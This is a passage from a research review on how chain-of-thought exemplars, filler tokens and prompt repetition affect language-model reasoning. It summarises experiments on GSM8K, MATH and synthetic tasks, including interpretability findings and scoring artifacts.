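Wei and colleagues replaced each rationale in their exemplars with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation that solves the problem. On GSM8K, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B then did about as well as with standard prompting. The test was slightly biased against the extra-computation view because the rows of dots were shorter than the rationales they replaced. For example, the written solution to the cafeteria problem is several times longer than its equation, 23 − 20 + 6 = 9, which has only about a dozen characters.

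To account for length, Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 sets of steps for each question, then replaced the steps with filler dots of various lengths, up to that of the longest sample. Accuracy didn't rise on any of their eight benchmarks. It fell slightly on two as the filler got longer, perhaps because the model had rarely seen long rows of dots in training. However, written steps had raised accuracy by 15 points on AQuA and by less than 5 on every other benchmark, so only AQuA had a sizable gain that filler could have reproduced.

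*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 didn't benefit from filler on common benchmarks either. These results make it hard to believe that exemplars helped the models of 2022 mainly by allowing more parallel computation. But the models might have been unable to use filler, or they might just never have learned how.

### Training a model to use filler

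In 3SUM, the main task Pfau and colleagues used to train a transformer, the model must decide whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the answer is yes, because with 75, 22 and 13, the sums 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero.

A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples, and a layer of attention is suited to comparing pairs. With enough dots after the list, the model can divide up the work:

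1. Each dot takes one pair of strings and adds them.
2. In the next layer, each dot looks for a third string that would bring its sum to zero.
3. The answer token checks whether any dot found one.

No pair depends on any other, so the model can do all of this in parallel.

The researchers trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, it scored 100% with filler dots and 66% without them, which was close to guessing, even though the version without dots had trained for five times as long. On lists of six, the model could learn the task with or without them. To test whether the model used the dots, the researchers froze most of a trained model and retrained its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when the model had 60% of them.

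In the second task, a random shift changed every digit in a list, and the model had to count the pairs that originally added up to zero. The last token of the input identified the shift, so the model couldn't start on the sums as it read the list. The filler repeated the list with a dot after each entry. The best of five runs scored 78.7% without filler, 93.6% with it and 95.1% with written steps, so filler produced about 90% of the gain that written steps did.

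These results depended on unusual training data. Half of the training sequences had dots, and the other half had written steps that spelled out the parallel method by listing the pair sums in a fixed order. When the researchers trained on dots alone, accuracy on a slightly longer version of 3SUM stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. They also tried more natural written steps, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, but in eight of nine runs the model didn't learn to use filler from them. Ordinary text contains a lot of this sequential reasoning and probably much less of the parallel kind, which may be why the language models of the time didn't benefit from dots.

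In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) put the filler into pretraining instead, inserting a new "pause" token at random points in the training text. They then fine-tuned the model on each task with 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer. A one-billion-parameter model improved on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 points on one reading-comprehension benchmark, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on GSM8K. When the pauses appeared only in fine-tuning, the results were mixed, and the GSM8K score fell.

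Goyal and colleagues tested whether pretraining with pauses simply produces a better model. When they left the pauses out after pretraining, they found clear gains on only two tasks, so most of the improvement came from using the pauses when answering. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains abstract tokens to serve as a reasoning trace. If the model picks these tokens itself, they can carry results forward, so they are more like written steps in a private code than filler.

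### Later models that use filler without special training

By late 2025, some models could use filler without any training designed for it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models ten exemplars with answers but no rationales and made them answer immediately. He tested them on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests, and on computer-generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven nested operations on numbers between −99 and 99.

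The filler was counting, up to 300 for the competition problems and up to 100 for arithmetic. In a separate condition, he repeated the problem instead, so that it appeared five times for the competition problems and ten times for arithmetic. These are some of his results, in per cent correct:

| Model | Competition, plain | With filler | With repeats | Arithmetic, plain | With filler | With repeats |
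|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, gained about 6 points from filler on the competition problems and 12 on arithmetic. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, like GPT-4, gained nothing measurable from filler on either set. Filler helped Gemini 3 Pro on the competition problems but lowered its arithmetic score by 21 points. Repeating the problem instead raised its arithmetic score by 15 points, so the length of the prompt alone doesn't explain the drop.

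The competition problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so filler might have helped only with that part. Greenblatt writes that his results neither show this nor rule it out, but he guesses that at least repeats help with more than arithmetic.

Smaller models can apparently gain too. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested six kinds of filler, such as spaces and full stops, on open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion, gained the most, up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions. More than about a thousand filler tokens almost always ruined accuracy. Jang and colleagues suggest that small models need the extra capacity more. That would be surprising, since weaker models gained least in Greenblatt's results. The 12.4-point gain was also the best result from many combinations of model, filler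 and length, and filler might have changed which option letter a weak model tended to choose without helping it solve the questions.

### An eighth of the gap

With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same competition problems. Treating the immediate answer as the baseline, the share of the gain that filler keeps is

(51.0 − 45.2) ÷ (90.6 − 45.2) = 5.8 ÷ 45.4 ≈ 0.13

or about an eighth. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the model had 12,000 tokens for its reasoning and far fewer tokens of filler. But more filler didn't close the gap. Opus 4.5 scored 51.5% when the filler counted to 1,000 and 50.2% when it counted to 3,000. Width seems to run out quickly, at least on these problems.

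The model got 45.2% of these problems right at baseline, with no written steps and no filler, so it can already do much of the computation that a person would do on paper in the passes it makes as it reads the question and starts its answer.

### Is it really extra computation?

A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that language models are sensitive to the details of a prompt. The talk of filler and "extra space to process the problem" might just suggest to the model that the situation calls for a correct answer. Greenblatt then ran some controls with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems:

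| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2 |
| Filler, with the usual explanation | 51.1 |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4 |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1 |
| Explanation, but no filler | 45.8 |

The gain appeared only when the tokens themselves were present, and their description made almost no difference. These controls address the objection as the reader put it, but they don't rule out that 300 extra tokens change the model's behaviour in some way unrelated to working on the question.

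Moving the filler is a better test of that. If filler comes before the question, the prompt is just as long and just as odd, but the model can't use those positions to work on a question it hasn't read. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried this with Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause" as filler. They tested it on multiplying four-digit numbers and on nested arithmetic like Greenblatt's, again in per cent correct:

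| Filler | Multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 45.8 |
| Before the question | 73.4 | 44.2 |
| After the question | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| After the question, written by the model | 82.0 | 53.5 |

Filler before the question made no clear difference. The last row shows that the model gained about as much from writing the filler itself as it would from ordinary written steps.

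Filler can also help for reasons other than extra computation about the question. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put long rows of slashes before the question and found small improvements in all six of the open models they tested, between 0.3 and 2.6 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. They think the slashes draw a little attention away from the real tokens, which shifts the activations in the network's first layer and leaves fewer of them near zero. They got similar improvements by shifting those activations directly, with no slashes in the prompt.

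Baherwani and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-235B when the prompt contained no exemplars. Counting as filler raised its accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler from drawing on anything earlier in the prompt, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model couldn't have been working on the problem at those positions, so nearly all of the gain must have had another cause.

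The kind of filler also matters more than it would if only the number of positions counted. Almost all of the 17 kinds that Baherwani and colleagues tried helped Opus 4.5 at least a little. But when the filler was animal names, Qwen3.5-397B's score on multiplication fell from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. A filler test can therefore fail because the filler disrupted the model, and this may have affected some of the early negative results.

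A gain of two or three points from filler tokens is weak evidence of extra computation unless the experimenters also moved or blocked the filler. The Opus 4.5 results are stronger evidence because the gains are larger and disappear when the filler comes first.

### Repeating the problem

Repeating the problem tests something slightly different from adding meaningless tokens, because the repeated text has meaning. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so every token in the second copy can draw on the whole problem.

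Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, measured how much this matters. In early 2025, they ran seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a range of benchmarks and asked them not to reason. Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. One task was to give the 25th name in a list of 50, with the question at the end. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21% to 97%, presumably because the model could use the question while processing the second copy of the list.

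Leviathan and colleagues found that padding the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated prompt didn't help. So for these models the benefit came from reading the question again, not from having more positions. This fits Greenblatt's finding that repeats tend to help weaker models more than filler does. Qwen3-235B, for example, gained 4 points from repeats on the competition problems and only 1 from filler. Opus 4.5 gained almost the same amount from each, perhaps because such a model can use a row of numbers to go back over the question about as well as it can use a second copy.

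Repeating the prompt made little difference when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step. It improved results in 5 comparisons, worsened them in 1 and tied in 22. They point out that models often begin their reasoning by restating the question. Some of the benefit of written steps could come from this restatement. Like filler, it gives the model extra tokens to compute over, but its content matters, and most filler experiments leave it out.

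### What happens at the dots

The most direct evidence comes from models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, using five exemplars that also contained filler. Their most informative task defines several variables with nonsense names and asks for a value that depends on two of them. For example, one problem sets *bec* to 50 and *cad* to 2 × *bec* − 21, then asks for 2 × *cad* − 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, and ignore the other variables.

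Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these problems from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36% on a slightly easier version. Filler placed before the question did not help on any of the four tasks tested.

The researchers used the logit lens to see what the model computed at the dots. This method converts the activity at an intermediate layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They then ranked the numbers it produced across all the filler positions. On problems that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the value of the middle variable (79 in the example) was among the top two numbers 82% of the time, even though it appears in neither the prompt nor the output.

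In a second task, the model had to add the atomic numbers of two elements. The first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum only in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both atomic numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing.

A number can be readable from the model's activity at the dots without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues also tested whether changing that activity changed the answer. They took 409 pairs of equation problems that had the same arithmetic but different intermediate values, and copied the model's activity at the dots from one problem into the other. The first problem's answer rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible tokens for the second. The model's answer changed 35% of the time, but it matched the first problem's answer only 6% of the time, which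 isn't surprising, since the model could still read the second problem. The dots carried information that the model used, but it didn't rely on them completely.

Brauer and colleagues then compared how DeepSeek V3 solved the equations with no filler, with 25 dots, and with written steps. Without filler, the values appeared one after another at a single position, early values in lower layers and later values in higher ones. With dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over many positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler thus spread a single pass over more positions, while writing let the model finish one step and start again from the result. This is the difference between width and depth that the theory describes. However, the comparison is visual and averaged over 500 examples of one task, and they don't claim it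 proves that the two methods are different algorithms.

### Why DeepSeek V3 gained so much in one experiment and so little in another

Greenblatt tested DeepSeek V3 as well and found almost nothing. Baherwani and colleagues tested a later version, V3.2. Together, the results look like this, in per cent correct:

| Experiment | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Nested arithmetic | 16.7 | 18.0 |
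| Greenblatt | Competition problems | 28.2 | 30.4 |
| Baherwani and colleagues (V3.2) | Nested arithmetic | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| Baherwani and colleagues (V3.2) | Four-digit multiplication | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Brauer and colleagues | Adding two atomic numbers | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| Brauer and colleagues | Finding a letter in a name | 61 | 70 |
| Brauer and colleagues | Adding a number to a fact | 54 | 72 |
| Brauer and colleagues | Equations | 31.1 | 61.0 |

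The gain on the competition problems is statistically significant but small, and the gain on Greenblatt's 600 arithmetic problems is not significant. A test of that size could miss a gain of two or three points, but not one of thirty.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. The two experiments on nested arithmetic agree, and Baherwani and colleagues found a clear gain on multiplication with the same model and the same kind of prompt. Three other open models, including Llama 4 Maverick, also improved on multiplication but not on nested arithmetic. The choice of filler could explain a smaller part of the disagreement. Greenblatt chose his filler lengths based on results with Claude models, while Brauer and colleagues tried several lengths on each task.

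It is less clear what makes a task suitable. Multiplying two long numbers involves many small products that the model can work out independently of each other, so extra positions should help. Nested arithmetic is a chain of up to seven operations, and extra positions won't help a model that runs out of layers partway along the chain. The equations also form a chain, but it is short and the sums are easy, so the model may have enough layers and still make mistakes that extra positions help it avoid. Opus 4.5 might gain on nested arithmetic because it can fit more operations into one pass.

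This is a guess, and one row of the table goes against it. Looking up two atomic numbers is about as parallel as a task can be, yet filler added only 3 points. An experimenter could test the idea by lengthening the chain in the equation problems one operation at a time, keeping the numbers small. If layers are the limit, filler should help less as the chain grows, while written steps should help as much as before.

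### What this means for exemplars

The experiments give the extra-computation view evidence it lacked in 2023. Some large models use additional token positions to work on a question even when the tokens are meaningless, and this can double their accuracy on a suitable task.

Extra parallel computation (width) can't explain the 2022 results, because PaLM 540B gained 39 points on GSM8K from rationales and almost nothing from dots. Even for Opus 4.5, filler doesn't provide most of the benefit of written reasoning on competition problems. The rest could come from depth, from easier steps or from both. Filler experiments can't separate these explanations, because replacing the reasoning with dots removes both the intermediate results that later steps use and the helpful content.

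Exemplars seem to matter even for filler. In one set of tests by Baherwani and colleagues, 13 of the 17 kinds of filler lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no exemplars. When the prompt had two exemplars with the same filler, all 17 raised accuracy, by 3 points on average. These exemplars had no reasoning to copy or method to learn. They may have helped by showing that a short answer follows the filler, which is close to what the format view would predict. The researchers also tried to train the same model to use filler by rewarding correct answers. It came to prefer some kinds of filler to others, but filler gave it no lasting advantage.

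## Do exemplars still help recent models?

The rationales in 2022 prompts got models to write steps, and may also have helped them choose which steps to write. Many newer models write steps without being asked to. If exemplars still help such a model, they must do something besides trigger step-by-step reasoning, such as show how to lay out the answer, clarify the task or demonstrate a better method.

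If exemplars don't help recent models, the conclusion is less clear, because two explanations would fit today's results equally well. Exemplars may only ever have triggered reasoning that models could already do, or they may have taught earlier models methods that later models learned in training.

### The last number in the response

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested instruction-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, plus one from Mistral. They used GSM8K and MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems for high-school students. Every prompt, with or without exemplars, told the model to reason step by step and to use a typesetting command to put its final answer in a box.

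On GSM8K, the models did best with no exemplars once the researchers changed the evaluation software to read the number in the answer box. Exemplars had seemed to help when the software took the last number in the response as the answer, because models without exemplars often wrote more after the box. In one problem, about how fast Marissa must walk the rest of a route, the model put the correct answer, 6, in the box, but the software recorded 12. The exemplars ended with the boxed answer, so a model that copied them also stopped there.

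That comparison was lopsided, because they corrected the scoring only for the prompts without exemplars. When they later corrected it for every prompt, the result mostly held. They chose exemplars in seven ways, such as favouring long solutions or a varied set of problems. With eight exemplars, most models did about as well as with none, or worse. Where exemplars helped on GSM8K, the advantage was often around 0.2 percentage points, or two or three of the 1,319 questions. On MATH, almost every prompt with exemplars did worse than prompts without them.

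Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, show how large a scoring effect can be. They drew exemplars at random from GSM8K's training set, whose solutions put a row of four hash signs before the answer. They then scored the same responses in two ways, either by looking for the hash signs or by asking the model to restate its answer as a single number. The results, in per cent correct, were:

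| Exemplars | Qwen2.5-7B, hash signs | Qwen2.5-7B, restated | Llama-3.1-8B, hash signs | Llama-3.1-8B, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 86.9 | 10.6 | 78.0 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 85.8 | 51.6 | 79.0 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 87.6 | 72.9 | 80.2 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 86.4 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 78.8 | 79.3 |

Exemplars taught Qwen to write its answers with hash signs, which makes it seem to learn arithmetic when only answers in that form are counted. With one exemplar, 96.5% of its responses had no valid answer in that form, although most had solved the problem.

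This fault can't explain the gains reported in 2022, because Wei and colleagues compared exemplars that had rationales with exemplars that didn't, and both kinds showed the model how to state its answer. The fault is mainly a problem when one prompt has exemplars and the other has none.

### When exemplars get in the way

Pushkin and colleagues also tested Mathstral, a model with 7 billion parameters that Mistral trained for mathematical reasoning. These are the three models' results on GSM8K with restated answers, in per cent correct:

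| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Eight GSM8K exemplars | 73.0 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| The same, with instructions on answer format | 74.2 | 82.7 | 79.3 |
| Eight exemplars written by the model | 83.3 | 89.4 | 75.8 |
| Eight written by the model after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5 | 91.5 | 82.0 |

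Mathstral scored about 11 points lower with the GSM8K exemplars. The drop almost disappeared when the exemplars were Mathstral's own solutions to problems from the same training set, so the likely cause is the style of the human solutions. Pushkin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction, in which a model that needs no guidance still has to adapt to someone else's writing style. The comparison isn't perfect, because they kept only the model's correct solutions, which would favour easier problems.

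Their case is weaker for Qwen. They write that its score with GSM8K exemplars never exceeded 83.4%, but their own table includes a score of 87.6% with four exemplars, only a point below its score with the question alone. Most of the drop in Qwen's score appeared when the prompt also gave instructions on the answer format.

Llama is the exception, since the same exemplars raised its accuracy by 12.5 points. Without them, it sometimes answers first and explains later. Asked how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks, it began with "16 liters", worked out the correct amount, 15, and then kept reasoning and returned to 16. The exemplars probably helped by putting the reasoning before the answer, though the step-by-step instruction raised accuracy slightly more. Exemplars may also have a further benefit, because 16 of the kind in the last row brought Llama to 84.4%, three points above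 the instruction alone.

### Do recent models ignore their exemplars?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars. They left the exemplars' questions intact but damaged the solutions by replacing half the words with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most cases this made little difference to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters.

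They also found that Qwen2.5-7B gave the exemplars little attention weight. But they examined only one of the model's hundreds of attention heads, in the final layer, and on only one question.

"Ignore" seems too strong, because a model that ignored its exemplars would not have copied their endings, and Mathstral would not have lost 11 points. In another test, Cheng and colleagues masked the question in each exemplar, then the solution as well, and finally the closing words "So the answer is". Under the original scoring, accuracy fell at each stage and ended at the level without exemplars. Because that scoring rewarded responses that ended with the answer, the test mostly measures whether the model copied the ending.

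Cheng and colleagues also tested exemplars written by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning-trained one, in case the usual exemplars were too easy to teach these models anything. The new exemplars worked better than the usual ones, but in most settings they didn't beat having no exemplars. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which scored slightly higher on MATH with six exemplars from Qwen2.5-Max than with none. R1's solutions include self-checks, such as "Wait, let me make sure I read that correctly", but the models shown them didn't pick up the habit. These models readily copied a closing phrase, so exemplars may mostly affect the surface of what they write.

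### Models that still gained

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, exemplars clearly improved the accuracy of three weaker models (Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen-7B and Llama 3.2 1B), even with corrected scoring. Size alone didn't determine which models benefited, since Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without exemplars even though it is much smaller than Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have learned patterns of reasoning in training that older ones have to get from the prompt.

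They argue that once the scoring is fair, any remaining gain must come from better reasoning, but that doesn't quite follow. The corrected software reads the number in the box, and a weak model may leave out the box unless exemplars show it. If the software marked those answers wrong, some of the gain would still come from format. Every prompt also told the model to reason step by step, so a missing request for reasoning can't explain the gain, but a weak model may not follow that instruction reliably.

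### Starting the reasoning in other ways

If exemplars mainly trigger step-by-step reasoning, other methods should trigger it too. Wang and Zhou showed in 2024 that changing the decoding rule, which picks each token from the model's probabilities, can produce such reasoning even when nothing in the prompt asks for it. The model must already have assigned some probability to those steps.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, flipped a switch inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They proceeded in three steps:

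1. They ran 1,000 GSM8K training questions with a prompt for a direct answer and with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and found the features whose activity differed most when the model began to respond.
2. They raised these features one at a time to see which ones improved the answers.
3. They took the best feature for each model and raised it on new questions, only while the model produced its first token.

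The prompt still asked for a direct answer, but the models started to reason. On GSM8K, in per cent correct:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, feature raised | Asked for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 |

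Asking for steps improved on direct answers, and one push at the start produced between 71% and all of that gain. With the push, the largest model also wrote 53 tokens on average instead of 268. The Qwen comparisons may overstate how well the push works, because a length limit may have cut off some of the step-by-step responses on GSM8K. On another benchmark, nearly all of those models' step-by-step responses were about 510 tokens long, which suggests that a limit cut some of them off there.

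He and colleagues checked that the feature didn't just respond to text that looks like reasoning. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to restate each problem using words like "First" and "Therefore" without calculating anything. The feature was less active than when the model answered directly. They also suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B while it reasoned step by step. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the responses got slightly longer. This is further evidence against the idea that length alone helps, unless suppressing so many features damaged the model more generally.

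A feature contains no worked examples, so these models must already have been able to solve the problems. But He and colleagues compared instructions, not exemplars, and we don't yet know whether exemplars activate the same features.

Training can make it unnecessary to prompt a model to reason. Mathstral reasons well from the question alone, and the step-by-step instruction adds only 2.3 points. Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning it already has, which is roughly what exemplars did for base models.

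### Few-shot prompts for reasoning-trained models

DeepSeek has reported that exemplars can make R1 perform worse, as Cheng and colleagues note, and developers typically recommend prompting such models without exemplars. One plausible reason is that an exemplar's short solution conflicts with the long reasoning the model learned in training. Another, described in *From Harm to Help*, is that reasoning-trained models sometimes copy steps from an exemplar that resembles the question.

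Asking these models to reason step by step doesn't do much either. Researchers at Wharton gave models difficult science questions and asked them either to think step by step or to answer immediately. The step-by-step instruction raised average accuracy by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. Such models probably reason before they respond whatever the prompt says.

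Even so, exemplars can still help the models of 2026. On Qiu and colleagues' hardest logic questions, correct exemplars raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 5 points, though they made Gemma-4-31B slightly worse.

### Unfamiliar ways of answering

GSM8K is a poor test of what models can still learn from exemplars, because its questions are clear and models have seen many problems like them. Exemplars help more when the user wants an unusual kind of answer.

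*EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with styles meant to save tokens. One of these is Skeleton-of-Thought, in which the model writes an outline and then fills it in. Without exemplars, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 90.6% with ordinary reasoning and 70.1% with Skeleton-of-Thought. As the number of exemplars rose from 1 to 12, Skeleton-of-Thought's accuracy approached that of ordinary reasoning on GSM8K and 500 MATH problems. With four or more exemplars, it did better than ordinary reasoning on CommonsenseQA. Exemplars made little difference to ordinary reasoning, which the model could already do.

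Exemplars from another subject also helped with the outline style. When Huang and colleagues used logic puzzles as exemplars and tested the model on mathematics, accuracy started far below that of ordinary reasoning but rose substantially as they added more exemplars. Logic puzzles don't show how to do the mathematics, so the model was presumably learning how to organise an answer. Two terser styles gained little from extra exemplars on GSM8K and were harmed most by errors in the exemplars, which barely affected ordinary reasoning.

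A private notation is a purer case, because a model can't guess it. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, used exemplars that turn a request for a Python function into logic. Each requirement gets a label, such as "C5: the addition", and a formula joins the labels. A program repeatedly deleted pieces of the exemplars and kept each deletion only if the model still produced the same formulas for two test cases.

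Across six open models, the program could delete 65% of the characters on average. Models with about 70 billion parameters needed the least text. The program tended to keep labels and formulas and delete ordinary prose and notes on how one request related to another. In one example, it also removed the instructions around the exemplars, so the remaining text was enough to show both the task and the notation. The shortened prompts were sufficient on two test cases, but other requests might need some of the deleted text.

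### Invented rules

*To Think or Not to Think* (Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that requires learning a method, which is harder than learning a notation. Each exemplar starts with four random strings of letters. A procedure picks two strings, cuts them up and shifts their letters to make a new one. It does this three times, sometimes using strings it has just made, and the third new string is the answer. The prompt doesn't explain the procedure, so the model has to infer it from 39 exemplars. Exemplars with rationales also show the first two new strings.

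Eight models from the Qwen2.5 family, two of them trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, got every question wrong, even though the exemplars contained everything they needed. Neither the number of exemplars with rationales nor forcing the models to write steps made a difference. The limit of 1,000 tokens may have been too tight for the two reasoning-trained models, but it doesn't explain why the other six failed.

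The researchers then tried meta-training, which is training a model on prompts full of exemplars to improve its use of them. After 1,000 such prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 67% on new prompts when every exemplar had a rationale. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 15% at best, and the smallest stayed near zero. The larger model may have improved partly by learning how to cut and shift the strings, in which case the exemplars only had to show which strings to combine.

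Too many rationales in meta-training made models dependent on them. Kothapalli and colleagues showed this most clearly with small transformers trained from scratch on a similar task with abstract symbols. When every training exemplar had a rationale, their largest transformer scored about 93% on prompts with rationales and 18% on prompts without any. To vary the mixture, they set the probability that an exemplar in a given training prompt had a rationale to

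r = *u*^α

where *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the training prompts. A higher α means fewer rationales. With α = 2, a third of the exemplars have one on average, since the mean of *u*² is 1/3. The transformer trained on that mixture scored about 78% on prompts with no rationales, when the researchers made it write steps. It could work out the intermediate values from questions and answers alone. What a model gets from rationales thus depends partly on whether its training required it to manage without them.

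*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng et al., 2025) reports that chain of thought does relatively badly when a model has to infer a rule from examples in its prompt, because weak explicit reasoning adds noise. Models trained to produce long reasoning did not fully overcome this problem, despite using much more computation.

### Which views fit which models

For instruction-tuned models of 2024 and later, the arithmetic results favour the weak version of the format view. These models already reason well, and exemplars mainly affect how they write and where they put the answer. This effect can be harmful, which is consistent with the view, though its supporters rarely stress it. The Llama-3.1-8B result also fits the view, since exemplars helped the model about as much as a bare instruction did.

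The task-comprehension view better explains why exemplars help with private notations, where only the exemplars show the model what to write. It also predicts that exemplars will add little on GSM8K, where the question makes the task clear. Neither view explains how a meta-trained model can infer an unfamiliar procedure. That looks like learning a method, and so far the evidence for it comes from models specially trained to do it.

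The recent arithmetic results don't necessarily apply to the models of 2022. Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen-7B gained from exemplars even though their prompts already asked for steps. Similarly, text-davinci-002 did better with eight exemplars than with the instruction alone. For these older models, exemplars seem to have done a little more than trigger step-by-step reasoning, though some of the extra gain may have come only from marking the answer clearly.

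## What exemplar-perturbation experiments can and cannot show

To isolate the effect of one feature, a counterfactual prompt must change nothing else and leave the model no other way to reach the answer. Neither condition is easy to meet with text.

### Changing more than intended

When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh inverted the word order of the sports rationales, PaLM 62B's accuracy fell from 93.67% to 68.26%. They wanted to test whether the model needs familiar text, and chose this style partly because it is rare on the web. But inversion also moves the verb away from its object and makes the model name the sport before the player. Either of these changes, or the unfamiliar style, could have caused the 25-point loss.

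Some features can't be removed cleanly. The pattern in a sports rationale is its sentence structure, so the researchers imitated a prompt without a pattern by mixing rationales with different structures. The model then scored 79.01%, but we can't tell whether this was due to the missing pattern or to the inconsistency among the exemplars. In other tests, they changed the exemplar's question to match its new rationale, so most of these exemplars were still correct, as Wang and colleagues point out. For example, pairing a question about α toys with a rationale about α toys tests whether exemplars need to contain numbers, not whether their reasoning needs to be valid.

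Even text that looks neutral can greatly affect accuracy. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models finished solutions to GSM8K problems with the answer line replaced by a placeholder. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 41% when the placeholder was "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." and 90% when it was "The calculation above gives the result." The first placeholder made the model put a minus sign in front of many of its answers.

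*RATE* (2024) describes a way to detect such side effects when a language model does the rewriting. The experimenter asks for a second rewrite that undoes the first. If the result behaves differently from the original text, the rewriting must have changed something besides the intended feature. However, this check wouldn't help with inverted word order, because restoring the normal order would also make the sentences familiar again.

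### When the model has another route to the answer

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh accept that their method can mislead, and cite earlier research on unjustified and manipulated counterfactual explanations. To guard against this, they rely on changes that affect performance consistently. That helps when accuracy falls, but their best-known conclusion, about Greek letters, comes from a change that barely lowered accuracy.

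*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why such results are hard to interpret. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would break it. An experimenter who removed one rock at a time would see the bottle break each time and conclude that neither rock mattered. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, called preemption, a backup cause acts only when the main one is absent.

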